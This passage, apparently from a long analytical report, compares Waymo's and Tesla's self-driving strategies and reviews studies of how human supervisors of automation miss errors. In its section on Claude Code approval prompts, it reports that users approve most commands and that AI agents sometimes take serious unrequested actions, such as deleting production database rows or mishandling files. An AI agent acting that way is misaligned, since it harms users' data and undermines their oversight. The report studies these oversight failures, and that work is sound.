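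In the summer of 2025 Waymo also began letting 13- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix ride alone on accounts linked to a parent's, and by December 2026 the scheme covered eight cities. Riders' ages aren't part of the domain, but the scheme depends on the cars needing no supervisor, a role a 13-year-old can't legally fill in a Tesla.

### What widening cost

Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier. Its operating loss rose from $1.43 billion to $2.05 billion, according to Infobae. If Waymo sold 500,000 rides a week, or about 6.5 million in the quarter, the division lost about $315 a ride. That overstates the loss from running the taxis, because the division has other ventures and Waymo was also paying to develop its software and prepare new cities. To finance its growth, Waymo raised $16 billion in February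 and borrowed $5 billion in October.

The California filings show one of the costs, driving without riders, more directly. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, while rides fell by 3%. Its cars drove 47.9% of those miles without a rider, up from 41.1%. The average passenger trip was 4.25 miles, so Waymo drove about 8.2 miles for every trip it sold.

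Any taxi drives empty to its next passenger, so some of the empty driving has nothing to do with expansion. Hubbard suggests that the rise could have come from a fleet that grew faster than demand in a weak July and August, from cars driving in territory that Waymo was preparing to open, or from a poor distribution of cars while the freeways were only partly available. The filings don't show how much each of these contributed. The empty share had fallen from about 55% to about 42% as the service matured, then rose by roughly half that amount in a single quarter.

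Empty cars also need staff. Remote assistants helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. The rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters, so the work grew with the miles driven, whether or not anyone was in the car.

A driverless taxi company must do some of its work before it collects its first fare. According to EVXL's blog post *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), Waymo documented more than 13 million test miles in California before it received its commercial driverless permit there, while Tesla has recorded 562 since 2016. The Tesla figure evidently leaves out the supervised driving its customers do in the state every day. Because Tesla has documented so few test miles, its taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area still carry a safety driver, while Waymo's cars run without one on the same streets.

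Waymo tried to share some of these costs by working through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company took partners early on because it lacked scale, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Riders who opened the Uber app couldn't be sure of getting a driverless car. In May 2026, dozens of empty Waymo cars blocked a dead-end street in Atlanta, and Waymo blamed Uber's routing technology, according to a trade-press report cited by Infobae. From January 2028, Waymo will offer rides in both cities through its own app.

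### Tesla's long route to a driverless taxi

Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, and a year later announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving. In 2019 Musk described a "Tesla Network" in which owners would earn money by letting their cars work as driverless taxis, and forecast a million such taxis by 2020 (Sözcü, *Tesla araçlar taksi olacak*). Neither promise came true. Tesla has since told people who bought Full Self-Driving for cars with its older HW3 computer that this hardware can't support unsupervised driving, and has announced no clear plan for upgrading their cars (UA.News, *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, 2026).

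Meanwhile, Tesla reported in its update for the second quarter of 2026 that uptake of its supervised product was still growing and that more customers were subscribing when they bought a car. The broad strategy has therefore brought in early revenue, as its defenders said it would. They also expected the experience to remove the need for a supervisor, but that took Tesla far longer than Musk forecast.

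Tesla opened its taxi service, Robotaxi, in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). In terms of the four corners, the service was narrow and supervised, with a Tesla employee as the supervisor. Musk had told investors that it would reach half the American population by the end of 2025. At the start of 2026 it ran only in Austin and, with human drivers, in the Bay Area, according to TechSpot.

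Tesla then planned to enter seven more markets in the first half of 2026. Dallas and Houston opened in April, Miami by July, and Orlando and Tampa in late July. Phoenix and Las Vegas had still not opened in October. The first zones were small. Houston's was in the suburbs and had two cars, according to Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026).

Tesla also removed the safety monitors gradually. It counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026, but in April only about a dozen of the 40 or so cars in Austin were fully driverless. In August, 14 months after the first customer rides, the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

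Total driverless mileage then grew quickly, from 380,000 miles in July to one million on 3 September, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). Tesla reported nearly 2 million by the end of September and 3.1 million by 18 October. For both figures to be right, the fleet must have driven about 60,000 miles a day in October, up from fewer than 40,000 a day in September, which is plausible given how fast it was adding cars. In December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out that it didn't say whether the total includes miles with a monitor aboard.

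Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report breaks down the 3.1 million miles by location and driving conditions, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). About 68% were in Austin and about 5% in the three Florida cities combined. Some 862,000 miles were driven at night, but only 113,000 in rain. By the shortcut from the mileage calculation, 113,000 miles without a death could rule out only a death rate above about one per 38,000 miles, so the record provides almost no evidence yet of how safely the cars drive in the wet.

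Tesla also limited the hours of service. For much of the first year, cars ran from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., but in September 2026, with the monitors gone, they stopped at 10 p.m. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said round-the-clock service depended on a forthcoming component of version 15 of the driving software. Tesla then extended service to midnight in Austin, and in November to 24 hours a day in all eight of its driverless cities in Texas and Florida. It lengthened the hours as its confidence in the software grew, which is how proponents of a narrow start say a domain should widen.

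### The Cybercab

The Cybercab is a two-seat taxi that Tesla designed to drive without a human driver. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin on 3 September 2026 and in Dallas on 19 November. It has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. On the day of the launch, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a query into how Tesla had certified a vehicle without these controls and mirrors as meeting federal standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

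When Texas first published its register of automated vehicles in late May, it listed 42 Tesla taxis, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). By 17 November it listed 1,507, including 773 Cybercabs, compared with 1,321 Waymo cars, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Registration permits a car to operate but doesn't show that it carries passengers, so the register is a poor measure of which service is larger. Waymo is far ahead in autonomous miles, with more than 220 million driven by the end of March, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*.

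Tesla has also begun selling Cybercabs to individuals for $29,990 plus a compulsory subscription of $299 a month, with the first deliveries due in December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). The car is available to buyers only in the five Texas cities where Robotaxi operates. Before orders opened, Dow objected in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (2026) that customers would not be able to use the car at all. Even if it works as Tesla intends, a car without controls can go only where Tesla's software is allowed to drive alone. Cybercab sales will be an early test of Shashua's 2019 argument that a private driverless car would have to work everywhere to be worth buying.

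### Have the strategies converged?

Tesla's driverless product now resembles Waymo's in most respects that matter for the comparison. Tesla has also kept its supervised product as broad as ever.

| | Waymo | Tesla Robotaxi | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where, late 2026 | Zones in 15 US markets | Zones in eight Texas and Florida cities; Bay Area with a safety driver | Nearly any road |
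| Freeways | Suspended in November | Avoided | Included |
| Who supervises | Nobody | Nobody outside the Bay Area | The owner |
| Who runs the car | Waymo | Tesla | The owner |
| Distance driven | Over 220 million miles by March 2026 | 3.1 million driverless miles by mid-October | Over 10 billion miles |

Tesla's customers use the supervised system on freeways every day, but its taxis keep to low speeds and stay off freeways, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Tesla has tested the Cybercab on a freeway with a test driver on board, and Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel after it suspended rides there. So in mid-November neither company was selling freeway trips without a human driver. Freeways have no junctions or pedestrians, so they would have been an obvious place for Tesla to begin if 10 billion supervised miles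 had shown that its software could drive alone.

Tesla also has more to lose from an error in a taxi. Musk told investors on an earnings call that if Robotaxi injured even one person, it would be worldwide news and regulators would "immediately clamp down", according to AllMind's transcript. Tesla's terms for the supervised product make the owner responsible for driving. Tesla is cautious with the taxi and permissive with the supervised product, which fits this difference in responsibility.

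Tesla executives describe the geofence as temporary. Elluswamy said there was "no fundamental reason" for the Cybercab to stay in Austin and that Tesla had launched there because it had some cars available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026). If a shortage of cars were the main limit, Tesla could drop its geofences as production rose, but other company statements point to the software as the limit. On the same call, Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said the factory was building Cybercabs at the rate the service needed them, and in July Tesla had named reliability as the key to expansion, according to a summary of the earnings call in StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

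Despite its supervised miles, Tesla did not open new places faster than Waymo in 2026. Waymo went from six markets to 15 between February and November, while Tesla went from one driverless city to eight between January and November, counting neighbouring Dallas and Fort Worth separately. Tesla's zones are also smaller and slower, and in October its Miami zone covered mainly West Miami and a strip to the north-west. But Tesla reached eight cities within 17 months of its first paid ride, whereas Waymo was in six metropolitan areas more than five years after opening driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Some of that advantage may come from the supervised fleet, and some from starting a taxi service nearly five years after Waymo's public launch, with much better machine learning.

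Tesla also plans to limit unsupervised driving in customers' cars to geofenced areas at first. On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, Elluswamy said that owners in the United States might be able to use their cars without supervision from the second quarter of 2027. According to UA.News, the cars would first have to join Tesla's taxi network and would drive unsupervised only inside its zones. Sözcü adds that the date isn't a formal commitment, that commercial use of private cars in this way still lacks a legal framework across the United States, and that some older cars' computers may be too weak to take part.

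Waymo has moved less in Tesla's direction. In April 2025 it agreed with Toyota to explore using its technology in personally owned cars. According to InsideEVs, the Toyota vehicle that now has a date is a taxi, an electric bZ due to join Waymo's service from 2027. Waymo sells no supervised system to drivers, and it plans to expand to more taxi markets, including London and Tokyo.

The convergence is therefore one-sided. To remove the supervisor, Tesla adopted the narrow strategy, including employees on board at first, small zones and restricted hours. It also took on that strategy's requirements, since a Robotaxi zone needs cars, charging sites and the state's permission before Tesla can sell rides there.

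### What two companies can't settle

Waymo's lead in driverless service may have causes other than its strategy. Its cars use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, along with radar and cameras, whereas Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network trained to drive directly from their images. Tesla might have removed the supervisor years earlier if it had put lidar in its customers' cars, and Waymo might have failed with cameras alone, however small its domain, but neither possibility has been tested.

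Waymo also had a six-year head start on Autopilot, and its parent, Alphabet, could cover losses that few firms could survive. Tesla's entire operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was $0.9 billion, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), less than half of what Alphabet's Other Bets lost in the third quarter alone. Selling a supervised product may have been the only way a company that depends on its sales could afford to work on self-driving for a decade. Waymo's growth therefore doesn't show that a narrow start would work for a company with fewer resources than Alphabet.

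Both are also the best-known survivors of their approach. General Motors took the narrow route too, and its attempt was an expensive failure. Its subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

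## Studies of people supervising automation

The broad strategy depends on a supervisor who notices the software's errors in time to stop them. The share she stops is the catch rate, *c* in the earlier formula. To measure it, researchers must count both the errors she catches and the ones she misses, which few studies can do.

| Kind of study | What researchers can measure | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
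| Simulator or test track, with a planted error | How many people catch the error, and how fast | Whether they would act the same way on their own commute |
| Cars that record their drivers for weeks | Gaze, hands on the wheel, phone use | Whether a distracted driver would have missed a real error |
| Records of takeovers | When and how drivers step in | How many errors nobody noticed |
| Police reports and insurance claims | Errors that ended in damage | Often, whether the system was on |
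| Usage logs from AI agents | Approvals, refusals and interruptions | Whether the approved actions were harmful |

Only a planted error gives a catch rate directly. Studies of ordinary use can show whether the same lapses happen outside the experiment.

### Google's trial with its own employees

The freeway trial that Urmson described in his TED talk began in the autumn of 2012, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers used Google's Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway and merged manually, then settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew they would be on camera.

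They told Google that the car made their commute less stressful and tiring. One woman said she suddenly had the energy to exercise and cook dinner. Their relief probably came in part from no longer watching the traffic, though they had promised to keep watching it. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, described worse lapses than the search for a laptop. He said test users had napped and put on makeup, according to Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (2017). At the Frankfurt motor show he said one employee had fallen asleep at about 55 mph, Business Insider reported.

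Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but the research it looked at was discouraging. Drivers in a Virginia Tech study needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. Some participants in an NHTSA study took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert, long enough to cover more than a quarter of a mile at highway speed. A driver who has just looked up may also not understand what is happening around her. Google ended the freeway project in 2013 and set out to build cars that would make the whole trip without human help, partly because it also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

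None of these accounts gives the number of volunteers who stopped watching, or compares them with people driving unaided, who also sometimes reach for a phone. They also come from a company explaining why it chose driverless cars. Still, the trial shows that instructions, a signed promise and a camera did not keep every driver attentive, even among employees of the company that built the system.

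### How attention declines

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem among industrial operators. A designer automates a job because a machine does it more reliably than a person, then asks a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator tends to have to take over when the job is hardest, with little recent practice. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to driving. As the automation improves, drivers pay less attention to the traffic and become less able to resume control.

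Suppose an owner's car used to misjudge a merge every week, and after an update it does so twice a year. At first she watches each merge closely. After a hundred good ones she stops expecting an error, checks the mirror less and starts glancing at her messages. When the car next misjudges a gap, she has to look up, realize that the car isn't going to brake, and find the pedal. These steps take time she wouldn't have needed if she had been driving. If the error gives her three seconds, she may now need four. She catches a smaller share of the car's errors than before, even though her eyesight and reflexes are no worse.

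Simulator studies support parts of this account. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that people supervising a hands-off system reacted significantly later to staged hazards than people driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) reports that drivers looked at the speedometer less often under automation. That may be reasonable when the car controls its own speed, so looking less often isn't always less safe. People may be more careless in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, but the hazard experiment used a simulator for both manual and assisted driving.

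Researchers have also seen the decline develop in real traffic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab to record 20 volunteers as they got used to driver-assistance systems, according to Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Using Vehicle Safety Assistance Tech Lose Focus on the Road* (2020). Some used Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers within a lane and keeps a following distance. After a month, these drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the beginning, lead author Ian Reagan said in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

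*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a later study in which 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Drivers in all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third did not, but its drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

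The same collaboration observed 14 people driving a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, none of whom had used partial automation before. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. At the time, Autopilot judged attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel, and about half the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. As the weeks went on, they also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around each alert.

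IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure, because the alerts became more frequent but also shorter. The sample was also so small that one person caused 12 of the 16 warnings that ended with the system locking a driver out. Still, the drivers had adapted to what the monitor measured, so a company can't assume that fewer serious warnings mean drivers are paying more attention.

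Many owners stop seeing themselves as supervisors. In a survey of regular users, 53% of those with Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, according to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022). The differences between brands could reflect the software, the advertising or the buyers.

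### Drivers who saw the object and still hit it

Victor and colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, tested whether inattention is the whole problem, in which case a company could solve it by making drivers look at the road. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed two of the experiments, with 76 drivers.

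Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a closed rural road near Gothenburg, following another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which worked almost perfectly. The researchers told participants to supervise continuously and override the car when necessary, and explained what it couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty of the 76 participants got detailed classroom training and the other 16 got written instructions. An experimenter watched each driver's eyes on a video feed and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away.

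After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a garbage bag or a stationary "balloon" car. The driver could have glimpsed the object from a crest about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it. The drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits and had seen it drive well for only half an hour.

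Pipkorn and colleagues compared the drivers who crashed with those who didn't. Requiring 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the car to deal with the object, and only those with high trust crashed. They gave these ratings after the event, so drivers who had just hit a garbage bag may have overstated their earlier trust to explain the crash.

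Pipkorn and colleagues summarise other analyses of the same experiments, which had similar findings. About 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. In the preceding half hour, 70% of them had paid little attention to the road, which was also a warning sign. They looked at the object when it appeared, but many didn't realise in time that they had to act.

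Each person met only one surprise, of a kind that left about three seconds to respond, so the 28% is not a general miss rate. It would be too high if some participants assumed that researchers on a closed track would not let them have an accident. But participants had used the system for only 30 minutes under close watch, whereas owners build up trust over months with no one watching, so the figure could be too low for owners. Drivers would probably catch more errors if the system gave a warning or failed more gradually.

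### Interventions and crashes on real roads

Drivers catch many problems without an alarm. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 clips of people taking over from driver-assistance systems. The clips come from 364 drivers in 99 car models, all with recording equipment that uses openpilot, an open-source assistance system. The carmaker's own system was in control in about two-thirds of the clips, and openpilot was in control in the rest.

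Many takeovers are routine, such as a driver braking for a red light that the system can't handle. Wang and Zhou removed turns, lane changes and stops of that kind, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or following. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged. This is partly because pressing the brake can itself switch the system off, but these drivers were still watching and chose to step in.

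Taking over did not immediately make the situation safe. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (the seconds until impact if neither vehicle changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake loses some of the distance she may need.

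Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to the drivers' responses and applied it to the moments before they took over. Drivers were more likely to disengage the system when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a person would. They therefore seem to step in when the car behaves differently from how they would drive. An error that looks like normal driving, such as a smooth start on a misread tram signal, may be much less likely to prompt them to take over.

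Most laboratory studies test a different task, in which an alarm tells the driver to take over. Response times vary widely, from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for non-urgent takeovers in an earlier study that Wang and Zhou cite. A Level 2 driver often gets no alarm, so these times don't directly show how often drivers catch errors. The takeover clips don't show this either, because they would not include a driver who missed an error without consequence. Some of the drives also came from openpilot users, who are probably more interested in the technology than most owners.

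Cars with partial automation might crash more than similar cars if supervisors often miss errors, and should crash less if the software and the driver correct each other's mistakes. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars, using data from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States (IIHS, 2024). Nissan Rogues with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, but adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, did not reduce claims further. BMW's partial automation also brought no statistically significant reduction beyond that of the other safety features.

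Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then examined police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for Rogues that had emergency braking and adaptive cruise control but no lane centring. Cicchino found that headlights were a likely reason for the difference, because Nissan's marketing materials showed that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The differences were greatest in the dark, and the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on.

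David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature "like power windows or heated seats". HLDI and Cicchino could not tell whether the system was on during any crash, and most owners use it only occasionally, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The cars were also five to 11 years old, with systems meant for main roads rather than city streets. For these two brands, the records show neither the kind of safety benefit Musk claimed for Autopilot in 2016 nor a surge of crashes from inattentive supervisors.

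### Better monitoring and more experience

Newer cars watch the driver more directly, with a camera that can check whether her eyes are open and pointed at the road. She can't fake this by nudging the wheel. Carmakers most often pair such cameras with partial automation, according to IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, and IIHS will not give a good rating for safeguards to a system that lacks a robust way of detecting when a driver's attention wanders. In its survey of Subaru owners, 63% said the camera helped them avoid distractions such as adjusting the radio, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. That figure reflects owners' opinions, and Subaru's camera also works when the owner is doing all the driving herself.

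Cameras probably help drivers catch errors they would otherwise miss while looking at their phones. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Autopilot study, said that escalating reminders are very effective at changing what drivers do, but that better safeguards were needed to ensure the change meant more attentive driving. The Volvo experiment suggests a limit to this method, because a camera would have recorded the 21 drivers who crashed as looking straight at the object.

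Another remedy is to keep the driver involved in the steering. Some systems stay on when drivers make small steering adjustments within the lane. In a survey, owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The survey did not measure what they did on the road. But this approach addresses what drivers expect of the car as well as where they look, because a driver who is already steering a little is less likely to assume that the car will handle everything.

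Experience may also help some people. InsideEVs described an experiment that tested whether drivers noticed a bear planted in the scene. People familiar with Level 2 systems noticed it best when the system was on. People new to these systems noticed it least with the system on and did moderately well with it off. Practised supervisors may use the effort they save on steering to watch more of the road, whereas many drivers in the month-long studies used it to eat or look at their phones. These results are compatible because people already familiar with a system are often the ones who liked it enough to keep using it.

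Evidence about drivers' attention is much thinner for Tesla's Full Self-Driving than for highway systems. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with users of Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving. One driver said of first using the car, "I was just not paying attention". Another sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the system shut itself off. A third found it easy to take over from Full Self-Driving, because with hands on the wheel any sudden jerk would disengage it. Interviews can show that these habits exist but not how common they are. Tesla counts each owner's shut-offs in order to suspend repeat offenders, and it could settle much of that question by publishing its records.

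### People approving an agent's actions

Most of the available evidence on how people answer approval prompts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission by default before running commands or modifying files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, which it attributes to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

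Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is more informative, because users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, usually before the work starts, while a permission prompt may be a line of code and the fortieth prompt that afternoon.

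Many users avoid permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment to find out whether people notice a harmful action. The participants, 1,053 paid professional testers, did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run if a tester approved it.

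Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier that judges whether each command is safe blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 13.6% refusal rate, if agents attempted ten such commands a day, their supervisors would approve between eight and nine of them on average.

This study is the closest parallel to the Volvo experiment, and it has some of the same weaknesses. The testers had paid work to finish and were not protecting their own code, so they had less reason to care than a developer whose project could disappear. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached their fiftieth prompt may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its classifier. But chance can't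 explain much in a sample of 1,053, and these flaws would have to be very large to make the 13.6% figure reassuring.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The gap is hard to interpret because flagged sessions are unusual and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Still, the manual-approval sessions show that harmful actions get past human approval outside experiments.

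Incident reports help to explain why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, counts problems with users' review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a script named setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports can't be used to estimate how often users catch harmful commands, because people seldom report the ones they refused.

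### Experienced users and extra time

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share grows with experience. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it is working, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions (a turn is the agent's work in response to one message). These figures come from an Anthropic study that appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic attributes the change to people switching from approving each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when they need to.

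If Anthropic is right, experience makes agent users more selective, whereas it made many drivers less attentive. This can't be confirmed from the logs. Users may interrupt to stop a mistake, add a forgotten detail or cancel a task they no longer want, and experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. People who reach hundreds of sessions are also the ones who liked the product. Interrupting an agent after it has started can prevent an hour of misguided coding, but a command that deletes a folder will usually finish before anyone can react.

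An office worker can take longer than a driver to check any one action, but can't spend that long on every action in a day. Checking 300 prompts at 20 seconds each would take 100 minutes, and nearly all of them would concern harmless commands. The Volvo drivers had about three seconds to act and caught 72% of the planted errors, while Anthropic's testers caught 14%, though they could have left the prompt waiting. The tasks differ too much to rank the two groups, but the testers missed most of the errors despite having time to check. Extra time seems to help when the decisions are few and the person can understand them, as with the plans that users often rejected.

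Companies could also measure reviewers' attention while they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists signs that it may be fading, such as faster reviews with the same approval rate, or spending no longer on complicated operations than on simple ones. It also suggests planting test items, called "canaries", and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. Planted commands would give each company a catch rate for its own staff on its own tasks, which Anthropic's paid testers can't provide. Tesla can't test its customers this way because it can't plant obstacles in front of them on public roads.

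## Crash records of driverless and supervised driving

Some errors that supervisors miss end in crashes, so crash records can show how safe each strategy is in ordinary use. Waymo and Tesla both publish comparisons in which their vehicles appear far safer than the average human driver. But the companies count different crashes on different roads, and Tesla's figures reflect the combined performance of its software and the owners supervising it.

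### Waymo's comparison

Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo counts its driverless crashes from these public reports, divides by its mileage, and compares the result with police records of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million driverless miles in a peer-reviewed paper. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, they found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had.

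By the end of June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

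Waymo's percentages imply that its serious-injury rate is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. An exact 95% interval for three events runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a comparison. By the earlier calculation, even 271 million miles without a death would fall just short of showing that its cars match the national death rate.

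The reductions differ by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with about 404 expected of human drivers, and in two single-vehicle crashes, compared with 72 expected. They were in 88 rear-end crashes, about half the 169 expected, and these make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. That is plausible, because a car that stops at a red light can still be hit from behind.

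### An outside check

A company has to report even contacts so minor that a human driver would soon forget them. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed either vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. It therefore limits its comparison with human drivers to crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

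In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), working for IIHS, read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They excluded incidents on private property, incidents where a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate touching the car.

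After exclusions, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind twice, compared with about 22 times for human drivers over the same distance.

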